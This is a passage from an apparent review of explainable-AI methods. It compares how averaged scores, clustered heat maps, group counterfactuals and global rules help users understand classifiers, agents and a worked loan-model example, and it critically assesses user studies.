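In another test, workers marked words that the worse classifier should ignore. They removed an average of 200 words when shown posts from the submodular pick and 157 when shown random posts, and the classifiers retrained using the submodular pick did better on the web pages. Both tasks suit the method because a user only has to notice that "host" has nothing to do with religion. Predicting the classifier's outputs would also require knowing how much each word counts.

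Coverage measures whether a feature appears, but not how the model uses it. In the loan model, LIME would normally give all three features some weight for every applicant, so a single applicant covers all of them and adding another doesn't increase coverage. The user might see B, whose debt has a weight of about −3, but no applicant with a clear record. The method works better for text, where each document contains only a few of many thousands of words. Ribeiro and colleagues left open how to apply it to images, where a patch of one picture has no obvious counterpart in another.

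### Averaging and plotting feature scores

A more common approach is to average each feature's scores over all cases. The table shows the gradients for debt in the loan model, along with Shapley values that use all six applicants as the baseline.

| Applicant | Debt | Past default | Gradient for debt | Shapley value, debt | Shapley value, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | no | −1 | 2.5 | 11.7 |
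| B | 10 | yes | −3 | 3.3 | −9.2 |
| C | 5 | no | −1 | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| D | 10 | no | −1 | 2.5 | 11.7 |
| E | 10 | yes | −3 | 3.3 | −9.2 |
| F | 20 | yes | −3 | −21.7 | −14.2 |
| Average | | | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average size, ignoring signs | | | 2 | 7.2 | 10.8 |

The average gradient for debt is −2, but none of the six cases has that gradient. The Shapley values for debt average to exactly 0. This always happens when the same cases serve as the baseline, because debt's contribution to the gap from C to B is equal and opposite to its contribution to the gap from B to C. Programs therefore average the absolute values, which removes the direction of the effect.

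The usual bar chart would rank income first (16.1), the default second (10.8) and debt last (7.2). Half of debt's total comes from F alone. A model with the flat 20-point charge would produce the same ranking (16.1, 10 and 3.1), so a user who looks only at the order can't tell the two models apart.

*Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) compared this average with three other summaries of SHAP scores, using a model that predicts from US census data whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains had the third-highest average but were among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower average (0.43 against 0.73) but were in the top three for 34%. Capital losses ranked eighth by average but second by range (the gap between a feature's highest and lowest scores), because a few people had very large losses.

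They then interviewed seven developers, who first saw the usual ranking and later all four. The developers became less certain that they understood the model. Okeson and colleagues reasonably consider this an improvement, since the developers' first answers had concentrated on a few top features. But nobody tested whether the developers' understanding got better, and some developers worried about how long comparing four rankings would take. Plots of the full distributions had been on the page from the start but had not made the developers more cautious.

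Plotting the explanations of individual cases together keeps much of the detail that an average discards. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) drew two kinds of plot for a model that predicts the risk of death from the health records of 14,407 people. One of them, the *summary plot*, has a row for each feature and a dot for each person, placed according to the feature's SHAP score for that person. Long tails of dots showed that some medical measurements with low average importance had a very large effect on the prediction for a few people.

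A *dependence plot* shows one feature, with a dot for each person placed by the feature's value and its score. When people with the same value get different scores, the dots spread out vertically, a sign that another feature changes the effect. For example, many people had a systolic blood pressure of 180, but their scores for it differed because high blood pressure raised the model's predicted risk more in younger people.

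The loan model has a little of this spread. Of the four applicants who owe 10, those with a clear record score 2.5 for debt and the defaulters score 3.3. With the flat charge, all four would score 0.8. The only sign of an interaction at that level of debt is therefore a gap of 0.8 points, which is small on a plot that also has to include F's −21.7. The interaction is clearer on the plot for past defaults, where F scores −14.2 and the other two defaulters score −9.2. With the flat charge, all three would score −10.

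A user can't tell from the spread alone which other feature is responsible, so Lundberg and colleagues also split each score into the feature's own effect and its interaction with every other feature. In the mortality model, being male always raised the predicted risk, and only the interaction scores clearly showed that the difference between the sexes peaked at age 60. But 79 features make 3,081 pairs, so somebody still has to choose which plots to look at.

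### Clustering heat maps into strategies

Averaging works even less well for pictures. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) note that a pixel's importance applies only to one image, so heat maps can't simply be averaged to learn what matters for a whole class. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) give the example of ships in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. A network may recognise one ship by its sails and another by its bow or wheelhouse, but the average heat map highlights only the centre of the picture.

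Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) computes an LRP heat map for each picture and then clusters the maps by similarity. The gaps between successive eigenvalues, calculated from these similarities, suggest how many distinct groups there are. A person then looks at each group and works out what its members have in common.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to an image classifier's heat maps for pictures of horses and found four groups. One group highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and the other two highlighted a source tag, a line of text printed on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag weakened the classifier's "horse" output, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the output from "car" to "horse".

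These checks matter because a cluster of heat maps gives only a hypothesis about what the model does. The heat maps highlighting the tag also formed two clusters, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones, which suggests that SpRAy was grouping them by where the highlights fell. The number of clusters may therefore differ from the number of strategies the model uses.

With SpRAy, the researchers also found a pattern they had missed when looking through heat maps for all 20 classes from a second model, a neural network. Clustering showed that the network recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding that a program had added to make the pictures square. Changing the padding strongly affected the output.

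*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies the same procedure to brain scans. It clusters the heat maps and averages them within each cluster, which keeps different strategies separate. It first reduces the maps to a resolution of 2 millimetres, so finer details are lost.

Clustering heat maps can also miss rare strategies. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used SpRAy to sort training pictures by whether they contained a misleading feature. They report that it worked poorly with complex features and when one group was very small, presumably because a few unusual heat maps seldom form a separate cluster. This seriously limits its use in safety work, where the rare group may be the most important.

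Clustering also works on tables of data, but the result depends on which scores are used. Clustering the loan applicants by their gradients separates defaulters from everyone else, which is the division the user needs. B's Shapley values, however, are closer to those of C, who has a clear record, than to those of either of the other defaulters, mainly because the defaulters' incomes differ so much.

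### Finding one change that works for many cases

Counterfactuals can be combined too. In *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, Warren, Guéret and colleagues (2023) got the idea from dairy farmers trying out a model that predicts disease in cows. If the model predicts that five similar cows will fall ill, a farmer may find one shared explanation more useful than five different ones.

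Their program starts with a case and its nearest neighbours that have the same output. It then

- generates an ordinary counterfactual for each case and notes which features change most often,
- takes values for those features from real cases with the other output,
- substitutes the values into every case in the group,
- keeps the values that change the output for the most cases.

For example, the loan model rejects B, D and F. If the program changes only income, it can copy a value of 60, 40 or 90 from the approved applicants. Only 90 gets all three approved, so the group counterfactual is "if your income were 90". That is correct, but D needs only 40 and B only 60. The shared target leaves out each applicant's distance from the boundary, which would have shown that debt affects them differently.

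Clearing the debt would also get all three approved, and a user would learn more from it. Under a flat 20-point charge, F would still be at −20, so F's approval would show the user that the charge isn't a flat 20 points. But the program wouldn't find this change in the table, because all the approved applicants have debt.

Warren and colleagues tested group counterfactuals on 207 people, using a model that predicts whether somebody earns more than $50,000. During training, participants guessed the model's output for 40 people and then saw the correct answer with a counterfactual. Some participants saw individual counterfactuals, others saw group counterfactuals, and the rest saw group counterfactuals with a note that the person belonged to a group with similar characteristics. All participants then predicted 40 new outputs without seeing explanations.

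Their accuracy was 81.6%, 83.9% and 83.2% respectively, with no significant main effect of explanation type. The researchers had expected the group with the note to do best, and a separate test found a significant trend in their predicted order. But on average that group did slightly worse than the one without the note, so the trend is weak evidence that the note helped.

Participants were already right about 80% of the time during training, which left little room for improvement. The model's predictions in the study were also all correct, so participants could do well without understanding the model, just by knowing who tends to earn a lot.

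The researchers also found that people tended to do better on sets of similar cases when the cases appeared close together, and they recommend showing grouped cases one after another. This is sensible, but the correlation was about as strong for individual counterfactuals (−0.43) as for group ones without the note (−0.38), and each figure comes from only eight sets. Seeing similar cases together may help whatever the explanation.

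Other methods are meant to cover a whole population. Warren and colleagues mention AReS, a 2020 framework by Rawal and Lakkaraju that produces global counterfactual rules. For the loan model, such rules would need separate targets for defaulters and everyone else, or they would have the same problem as the shared income of 90.

### When users do the combining themselves

People can sometimes find a general pattern in a few explanations without help. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that labelled an animal "wolf" if there was snow in the picture and "husky" otherwise. They showed 27 graduate students ten pictures with the outputs, then the same pictures with LIME explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. The change is large, although there was no comparison group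 that looked at the pictures twice without explanations. The rule was also about as easy to spot as possible, because it relied on one visible feature that always had the same effect.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested a harder model, a random forest that estimated the risk that a borrower would default from seven features, such as credit history and number of dependents. Participants saw 16 loan requests at a time in a spreadsheet, with the estimated risk for each. Red cells marked feature values that raised the estimate and blue cells marked values that lowered it, with stronger colours for larger SHAP scores. For one request, having three or more dependents lowered the estimate by 7 percentage points from a baseline of 32%.

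Forty people took part with a moderator present and 107 online. They explored the spreadsheet for up to ten minutes, then wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked. Next they answered eight test questions and saw how many of their answers matched the model's. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. The online participants also gave a rating after five minutes with the predictions alone.

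| Rated understanding after | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the SHAP scores | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an account of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In six of the test questions, participants predicted the risk for a new request by choosing one of five ranges. In the other two, they picked the riskiest or safest of three requests. Online participants got an average of 2.66 of the eight questions right, and those in moderated sessions got 2.85. Both groups did significantly better than the 1.86 expected from guessing, but only by about one question.

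Chromik and colleagues interpret the fall in ratings as an *illusion of explanatory depth*. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described this bias in 2002, after finding that people rated their knowledge of everyday devices and natural phenomena lower once they had tried to explain them. They suggested four reasons for it. People overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen, and mistake knowing the names of a system's parts for knowing how the parts work together. They also cannot easily tell when an explanation is complete, and they rarely practise giving one.

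Chromik and colleagues expected the first two to matter most for SHAP scores. Users turn single explanations into rules of thumb, and may not notice that the rules conflict until they try to state them. They also feel they know how the model works because they see a number for every feature, although the numbers don't show how the features interact. For example, someone who sees scores for B's income, debt and default knows every feature in the loan formula but not that the default multiplies the debt.

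Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and their comments fit this account. They all realised that features interacted but often misjudged how much. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk, without noticing that gender also played a part. Some assumed that increasing a feature's value always moved the risk in the same direction, and called the model illogical when it didn't. Some also struggled to tell when an unusual case was worth generalising from.

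The evidence for the illusion is clearest in the moderated group, whose ratings fell significantly when they had to write down how the model worked. They had also spent nearly ten minutes exploring the scores, while the online group spent under four. The online group's ratings hardly changed until people saw their results, and the drop then may partly have been an ordinary reaction to a bad mark.

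The test also required more knowledge than many people had claimed in their ratings. A rating of 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the features, which isn't enough to place a risk within a 20-point range. Everyone who took the test had seen SHAP scores, so the study can't show whether the scores helped or hurt people's predictions. It does show that people felt they had learned more from the scores than from the predictions alone, but could then predict very little.

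### Global explanations compared with local ones

If people combine cases badly, giving them a global explanation might work better. Schrouff and colleagues tested this with 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners, using explanations based on concepts such as "striped" and "horse-shaped" instead of pixels. Their method uses example pictures to find a direction inside the network for each concept, then measures how much that direction contributes to the output "zebra". This gives a score for one picture, and averaging the scores over many pictures gives a global score.

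An older method, TCAV, averages only the signs of a related measure, so small effects with a consistent sign count as much as large ones. Schrouff and colleagues found that this could make an unused concept look important. They trained a network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones, regardless of colour, but TCAV rated colour as significant in two of the network's three layers.

In the user study, participants saw 40 pictures and predicted whether a network would label each one a zebra. Those with no explanation were right 69% of the time, and those with only global scores 65%. Those who saw both the global scores and the local scores for each picture were right 82% of the time.

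The advantage of the combined explanation is little evidence of global understanding. Participants saw the local scores for the pictures they were predicting. For example, those scores were all zero for a cross between a donkey and a zebra, which the network didn't label a zebra. No group saw local scores alone, so the study can't show whether the global scores added anything. Schrouff and colleagues note that the task was local and included many borderline pictures, which may have put global explanations at a disadvantage.

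*Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of written explanation of heart-disease risk for patients. The local version gave the rule that applied to one patient. The global version gave that rule and all the rules that lead to a high-risk prediction. The 49 participants were crowd workers, mostly under 30, and each saw both versions in an easy and a hard form.

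Participants rated global and local explanations about equally understandable, but made more mistakes with the global ones when asked which features had influenced the prediction. The error rates were 19% and 30% for the easy and hard global explanations, compared with 7% and 13% for the local ones. Some of this difference comes from the scoring, because the researchers counted every feature in the tree as correct for global explanations, even though the question was about one patient. A participant who named only the features that applied to that patient would lose marks.

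Eleven participants strongly preferred local explanations. Another 16 strongly preferred global ones, though they criticised how those explanations were written. The other 22 rated global explanations highest but had weaker preferences. Many of them liked longer explanations that they had not fully understood, so preference is a poor reason for choosing a global explanation.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed data from 242 people who had decided on loans or job applications with an AI's advice. When the AI was right, people with local feature scores had 46% higher odds of deciding correctly than people with "model-centric" explanations. When the AI was wrong and unsure of its answer, local scores made people who enjoy effortful thinking more likely to copy the mistake, and people who don't much enjoy it less likely to.

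That reversal rests on only 133 decisions and barely reached significance (*p* = 0.041). In the loan study, the model-centric explanations were also Anchor rules, which give conditions that are nearly sufficient for one prediction, so they were not clearly global. Because all participants could see the AI's advice, the results don't show how well they understood the model.

### When a summary misleads more than a set of cases

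None of these experiments gave some people a summary and others a set of cases, then tested both groups on new inputs without help. The loan model shows that the better choice depends on whether a feature's effect varies between cases. Income has a gradient of 1 for everyone, so averaging its gradients loses nothing. A set of cases could be more confusing, because the Shapley values for income run from −20.8 to 39.2 and might suggest that its effect varies.

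A user who relies on the average of −2 for debt will be wrong about every applicant by one point per unit. A user who generalises from B's −3 will be right about defaulters and wrong about everyone else by two points per unit. The average error over the six applicants is the same, but the second user can discover the mistake by looking at A, while the first cannot tell that the −2 combines two different numbers.

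A set of cases loses this advantage when the group that the model treats differently is small. If only one applicant in ten had defaulted, the average gradient would be −1.2, which is close to correct for most people but badly wrong for defaulters. Five random cases would include no defaulter 59% of the time, and even 16 cases, as many as Chromik and colleagues showed at once, would include none 19% of the time. A user who saw only people with clear records would have no reason to suspect that debt ever counts for more.

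## Experiments comparing the modes on classifiers and price predictors

To find out which mode helps people learn the most about a model, researchers can explain the same model to several groups, using a different mode for each, and give every group the same test. They have run only a few such experiments. The results conflict, and many of the differences between modes could be due to chance.

### Predicting outputs for film reviews and incomes

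In 2020, Hase and Bansal tested several modes with both forward and counterfactual simulation. One of their neural networks sorted sentences from film reviews into positive and negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Each of them saw one of these explanations, or a composite of all four:

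- LIME scores for five features,
- an Anchor rule,
- a "decision boundary" explanation, which changes the input step by step until the output flips,
- the most similar prototype, with scores for the features that made it similar.

The table shows the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the explanations. The first two columns combine both simulation tests, and the last two combine both datasets.

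| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant: LIME's gain on incomes (*p* = 0.014) and the prototypes' gain in counterfactual simulation (*p* = 0.032). Both estimates are very imprecise, and LIME's true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 points. There were also 20 comparisons, including those for the composite, and about one in 20 would look significant by chance even if no explanation worked.

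Still, it makes sense that LIME did better on incomes than on film reviews. The income data has the same features for every person, so a participant who learns that education raises the predicted income can apply this to the next person, whereas a word that mattered in one review may never appear in another.

One test item shows the difficulty with text. The network rated a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive, and participants had to predict its output after several words had changed, including "bittersweet" to "teary". The output changed to negative. The Anchor rule identified only "bittersweet" as the word the original output depended on, so it didn't apply to the new sentence. LIME gave small weights to all five words it listed, so it didn't suggest that the output would change either. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct.

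The prototypes seemed to help only when people could look at them. In counterfactual simulation, participants could see the explanation of the original input while they judged the edited one. In forward simulation they had to rely on memory, and some said they struggled to remember what they had learned. The prototype group was also predicting the outputs of a slightly different model, because the prototype method needs a network that classifies by similarity to prototypes. Some of the group's result may therefore be due to the network and not the explanation.

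### Finding out which features a model uses

Naming the features that a model relies on is easier than predicting its outputs. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, using generated pictures of two invented animals made of blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy. One pair of legs is moved inwards on Peeky and outwards on Stretchy. The animals' colour and block shape also correlated with their kind, while background and posture were random.

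They could therefore change one attribute at a time and measure the effect on the output of a neural network trained on the pictures. The network relied mostly on the legs, less on colour, and less still on block shape. Changes to the background or posture also sometimes flipped the output, but in no consistent direction.

Three groups of 80 people each saw 50 pictures. The baseline group saw ordinary pictures in five columns, sorted by the network's predictions from high-confidence Peekies to high-confidence Stretchies. The counterfactual group saw rows in which a single animal gradually changed from one kind to the other. The third group saw "concepts", sets of pictures with highlighted regions that shared a pattern inside the network. All participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network.

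| Share who judged correctly | Pictures with outputs | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Average | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The averages for counterfactuals and plain pictures did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.441), but the counterfactuals were better for some attributes. Many participants reasoned that colour couldn't matter because both animals came in both colours, and most of them missed the colour bias. A row of counterfactuals makes this mistake harder to make, because the same animal changes colour as the output changes.

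However, the counterfactuals also changed the background slightly. On a scale from 0 to 1, it shifted by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour. Twenty-one people mentioned the change, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant. A counterfactual can therefore mislead people if the program that makes it alters anything the model doesn't consistently use.

People who saw concepts did much worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The highlighted region usually included the whole animal, so it couldn't show whether the colour, the shape or the legs mattered. An ordinary heat map would probably have the same problem, although no group saw one.

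The small advantage of counterfactuals may be overstated. After the test, the researchers removed 9 people from the baseline group, 18 from the counterfactual group and 21 from the concept group because their written answers suggested that they had copied and pasted or badly misunderstood the instructions. If confused people were more likely to be removed from the counterfactual group, this would have inflated that group's results.

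The test also didn't show whether participants understood how the attributes worked together. In the training pictures, colour helped to tell the animals apart only when the legs' position was ambiguous. A participant could correctly mark colour as relevant without noticing this.

### Which explanations people prefer

People's preferences among explanations are much clearer than the differences in what they learn from them. In *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues showed people an input, a neural network's output and two explanations, and asked which explanation was better. They collected 4,970 choices from 455 people. One explanation method showed the most similar training examples, and most of the others were forms of feature saliency.

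People preferred examples 89.6% of the time for images, 70.9% for audio and 84.8% for heartbeat recordings. For text, they chose LIME's highlighted words 70.4% of the time and examples 43.7%. The text examples were tweets that often seemed unrelated to the tweet being classified.

Jeyakumar and colleagues note that heat maps sometimes highlight things people consider unimportant, such as the sky around an aeroplane, which makes the maps less popular. But someone who knows the network relies on the sky can predict that it may fail to recognise an aeroplane in a hangar. Pictures of similar aeroplanes look more sensible but wouldn't reveal this problem. Preference studies can therefore favour an explanation that hides a flaw. The researchers caution that their results show which methods appeal to non-experts, not which are superior.

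Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, measured ratings and performance. Their 286 participants answered questions about imaginary people, with suggestions from a virtual agent that was sometimes wrong. Each participant saw one of seven kinds of explanation or none, then rated the explanations on 30 statements, for a total score between 30 and 210.

The group shown counterfactuals had the highest average score, 177, followed by the groups shown similar cases (172), feature importance (167), no explanation (158) and probabilities for each answer (145). Only the counterfactual group scored significantly higher than the group without explanations. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in how many questions they answered correctly, how often they followed the agent or how long they took.

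People who gave higher ratings answered slightly more questions correctly, but the correlation was only 0.15, so ratings accounted for about 2% of the variation in scores. The ratings are also hard to interpret, because most of the 30 statements were about "the explanations", yet people who had seen no explanations still averaged 38 points above the midpoint of the scale.

The experiment couldn't test whether anyone understood a model, because there was no model. The researchers wrote the suggestions and explanations, and told participants that a different agent answered each question, so nothing people learned about one agent would have helped them predict the next.

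Hase and Bansal used real models, and their participants' ratings were also a poor guide to how much an explanation helped. For film reviews, participants rated LIME highest (4.78 out of 7), but it raised their accuracy by only one point. For incomes, they rated prototypes lowest (4.20), although prototypes were the only explanations that clearly helped in counterfactual simulation.

### Interval counterfactuals for house prices

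Röber and colleagues produced their interval counterfactuals by searching for the nearest set of fixed-width ranges in which every combination of values gives the desired output. In their trial, each range covered 10% of the feature's full span.

For the loan model, incomes in the original table run from 30 to 90 and debts from 5 to 20, so the income range would be 6 wide and the debt range 1.5 wide. If the default stays on record and the debt range stays centred on B's debt of 10, B would see an income of 62.25 to 68.25 and a debt of 9.25 to 10.75. The lowest income and highest debt in these ranges would still pass, since 62.25 − 3 × 10.75 − 30 = 0.

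This is safer advice than an income of exactly 60, but the designer chose the width of the range, so it doesn't show how much variation the model allows. B might think an income above 68.25 would be too high, when the model would approve any higher income at the same debt.

The AI in the trial was a random forest that estimated Dutch house prices from ten features. The feature scores were SHAP values, and the counterfactuals showed how a house would have to differ for the AI to price it €50,000 lower. In the first round, all participants, including the control group, which got no explanations, saw 20 houses with the AI's prices and learned the true price after each estimate.

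People given interval counterfactuals had errors 0.164 standard deviations smaller than the control group's (*p* < 0.05). The reduction was 0.123 for ordinary counterfactuals (*p* = 0.079) and 0.097 for SHAP scores (*p* = 0.163). Röber and colleagues write that the results "clearly show the superiority" of intervals over the other explanations.

The results do not support this. Intervals beat the control group, but the researchers acknowledge that the differences between the explanation types were not significant. Intervals and ordinary counterfactuals differed by only 0.041 standard deviations, and a difference that small can make one result narrowly significant and the other not. The comparison with the control group is also weak evidence, because the researchers tested three explanations against it and mention no correction for multiple comparisons.

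The second round casts doubt on whether the intervals taught people anything about the model. Participants saw the explanation after each of 20 answers, but no group was significantly better at predicting the AI's prices. The groups did not differ significantly in their estimates of the true prices either, so the intervals' advantage did not last when people answered without seeing the AI's price. The experiment could have missed a small effect, though, because ten features are a lot to learn.

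Participants copying the AI's prices could explain the first result. Suppose a house is worth €300,000, the AI predicts €320,000 and a participant would have guessed €380,000. If the participant moves halfway towards the AI's price, their estimate becomes €350,000 and their error falls from €80,000 to €50,000, though they have learned nothing about the model. The interval group may have done this more than the others, since it also let the AI decide more often in the final round. The researchers could check this by measuring how far each group's first-round estimates were from the AI's prices, but they do not report this measure.

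### Rules and weights for a whole model

Most explanations in these experiments describe one output at a time. Bin Rawshan and colleagues gave people one explanation for the whole model, either a decision tree or a list of weights, both approximating a neural network with six features. They found that the better form depended on the data. Weights worked better on the wine data when people had to rely on memory. On the mushroom data, when people could see the explanation, those using weights predicted 65.6% of the outputs correctly, 13 percentage points fewer than those using the tree.

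The researchers suggest that the tree succeeded with mushrooms because it was slightly smaller than the one for wine and because the relationship between the features and the output was less linear. The loan model shows why linearity matters. A list of weights has to give debt a single weight, which will be wrong for defaulters, for everyone else or for both. A tree can first split applicants by past defaults and then treat the two groups differently. But each branch compares one feature with a fixed cut-off, so a tree would need many branches to follow a boundary that depends on income and debt together.

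In a preliminary study, 24 students thought aloud while using the explanations, and their comments suggest why trees are harder to remember. A student using weights could forget the numbers and still remember that a high alcohol content counted towards one type of wine, whereas a student using a tree had to recall which feature came next and its cut-off. One student realised they had compared a value with 0.56 when the correct cut-off was 0.72.

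Some students took a shortcut in counterfactual simulation by repeating whatever change they had made before. The researchers later built a computer model of how people in the main experiment reasoned. In this model, the shortcut accounted for about 43% of the edits by people who had learned from trees, and it was the least successful strategy.

People who learned from weights may have done much better at counterfactual simulation on the wine data partly because they made larger edits, and not only because they understood the model better. People who had learned from a tree made smaller edits, probably because they remembered a cut-off and moved the value just past it. The tree only approximated the network, so the network's boundary could be further away. In the researchers' simulations, larger edits succeeded more often, so people who overshot the boundary had an advantage.

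Everyone in the study also learned from some kind of explanation, so it can't show whether rules or weights are better than no explanation. About 300 more people failed a comprehension check and could not take part. The results therefore apply to people who can already read a tree or a list of weights, which many users may not be able to do.

### Counterfactuals in loan decisions

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared four kinds of explanation by asking 288 people to accept or reject loan applications. One group worked without AI, and another saw a random forest's recommendation with its confidence and overall accuracy. The other four groups saw the same information plus one kind of explanation each: three similar past applications, SHAP scores, an Anchor rule or three counterfactuals. Participants made eight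 practice decisions with feedback, then eight more without feedback, three of which involved applications the AI got wrong.

Participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than SHAP scores (*p* = 0.015). The odds of a correct decision were about 48% higher with counterfactuals than without AI (*p* = 0.0149) and about 40% higher with SHAP scores (*p* = 0.0349). Neither accuracy result met the threshold of 0.01 that Cau and Spano had set because they were testing several hypotheses, yet the abstract reports that counterfactuals "enhanced overall accuracy". The two effects are also too similar to be a reason for choosing counterfactuals over SHAP scores.

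An exploratory analysis separated the cases that the AI got right from those it got wrong. On the usual reading of its coefficients, counterfactuals more than doubled the odds of a correct decision when the AI was wrong (*p* = 0.0015) and made almost no difference when it was right. This would be useful if it holds up, because people often follow an AI's mistakes. But the result depends on just three loan applications, and counterfactuals for other applications might not work as well.

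Participants in Silva and colleagues' study had instead rated counterfactuals highest, but the two studies' displays were very different. Silva and colleagues used short, human-written descriptions of how the situation would have to change for the second most likely answer to be right. In the loan study, a program produced three altered applications with up to 11 attributes each, which users had to compare with the original, while the SHAP scores took up one bar chart. The low rating for counterfactuals in the loan study may therefore reflect the amount of reading rather than the use of contrasts.

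Participants only said whether they found the explanation easy to understand. They didn't have to predict the AI's recommendation without seeing it, so the rating also doesn't show that they learned less about the AI from counterfactuals.

### Why the results conflict

These studies use "understanding" to mean different things. Hase and Bansal measured how well people predicted a model's output, Röber and colleagues counted people's errors about true house prices, and Cau and Spano asked people whether they agreed with a statement. A mode could therefore do well on one measure and badly on another without the results contradicting each other.

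Even when every test asks users to predict the model's output, the choice of question can favour one mode. Suppose a tester asks whether the loan model would approve B with a debt of 6. A user who has seen B's gradient of −3 for debt can work out that the score would rise from −10 to 2. A user who has seen the counterfactual with a debt of 6.67 can answer immediately, but one who has seen only the counterfactual with an income of 60 has to guess. If the tester instead asks whether the record matters, a counterfactual that removes the past default gives the answer. The gradient doesn't help there, because a past default has no gradient.

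The results also depend on how a study scores predictions. Bin Rawshan and colleagues point out that an earlier test found Anchor rules more helpful than weights, whereas Hase and Bansal found more benefit from LIME's weights. Part of the reason may be that Hase and Bansal made participants predict every output. If people can skip cases, a rule that covers very few inputs may look excellent because people answer only when it applies, even though it explains little of the model's global behaviour.

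The comparison groups also differ. A group described as having no explanation often sees many inputs with the model's outputs, which is itself an explanation by examples. In the house-price trial, the control group saw 20 houses with the AI's prices before it had to predict any. The trial therefore tested whether scores or contrasts add anything to examples, which is harder than improving on no information. In the loan study, the baseline group did not see the AI's recommendations, so some of the apparent benefit of an explanation could come from the recommendation shown with it.

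Few experiments give each group the same amount of information, though Sixt and colleagues deliberately showed every group 50 pictures. An interval counterfactual contains two numbers for a feature where an ordinary counterfactual contains one, and the prototype explanations in Hase and Bansal's study included feature scores as well as an example. When such an explanation does better, the extra information may be the cause. Equal amounts don't necessarily make a comparison fair either, because a picture and a table with the same number of items can take very different amounts of effort to read.

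So few studies compare explanation methods that a single one can strongly influence the overall picture. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from working AI systems. Only four explicitly compared explanation methods. Feature importance appeared in 58 studies, 36 of which used nothing else, while counterfactual methods appeared in only five. About half of the purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer participants.

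The purposes of these studies suggest that global understanding gets little attention. Fifty dealt with decision support, where a clinician usually needs to judge the output for one patient. Another 24 examined what a system can and can't do, which requires some idea of its general behaviour. Only three used explanations to improve a model, and one used them to audit a model for problems before people relied on it.

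## Experiments comparing the modes on game-playing agents

In a game such as Pacman, each move changes the situation the player faces next, whereas a loan model's rejection of one applicant has no effect on who applies next. Users therefore have to follow whole sequences of moves to understand a program that plays the game. Researchers call such a program an *agent* and usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries out actions and a reward function gives it points for the results.

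A *state* is the agent's situation at one moment, and the *policy*, written π, is the rule that gives an action for every state. The policy is therefore the agent's global behaviour. A *Q-value* is the total reward to expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = expected value of *R*₁ + *γR*₂ + *γ*²*R*₃ + …

Here *R*₁ is the reward for the action itself, *R*₂ the reward one step later, and so on. *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An agent of this kind estimates the Q-values during training and then takes the action with the highest Q-value. Moving left can have a high Q-value even if the next square is empty, because there may be food further along.

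In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) give three reasons why agents are harder to explain than classifiers. A move may make sense only as part of a plan whose benefit comes much later. The reward function specifies the goal only indirectly, so even an excellent strategy may surprise people. There is also no fixed training set to take examples from, so someone has to run the agent and record what it does.

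### Choosing which moments to show

Most of a recorded game is routine, so a strategy summary shows only a few short clips, and the difficulty is choosing which ones. For example, a user would learn almost nothing about how a self-driving car reacts to a pedestrian from a summary that showed only an empty motorway.

Dan Amir and Ofra Amir proposed a method called HIGHLIGHTS in 2018. As Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, describe it, HIGHLIGHTS measures the importance of a state by how much a wrong move would cost:

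*I*(*s*) = highest *Q*(*s*, *a*) − lowest *Q*(*s*, *a*)

The program plays 50 games and computes the importance of every state. It saves the five most important, each in a clip of 40 states to give the viewer some context. After saving a clip, it waits 50 states before considering another so that the clips don't overlap.

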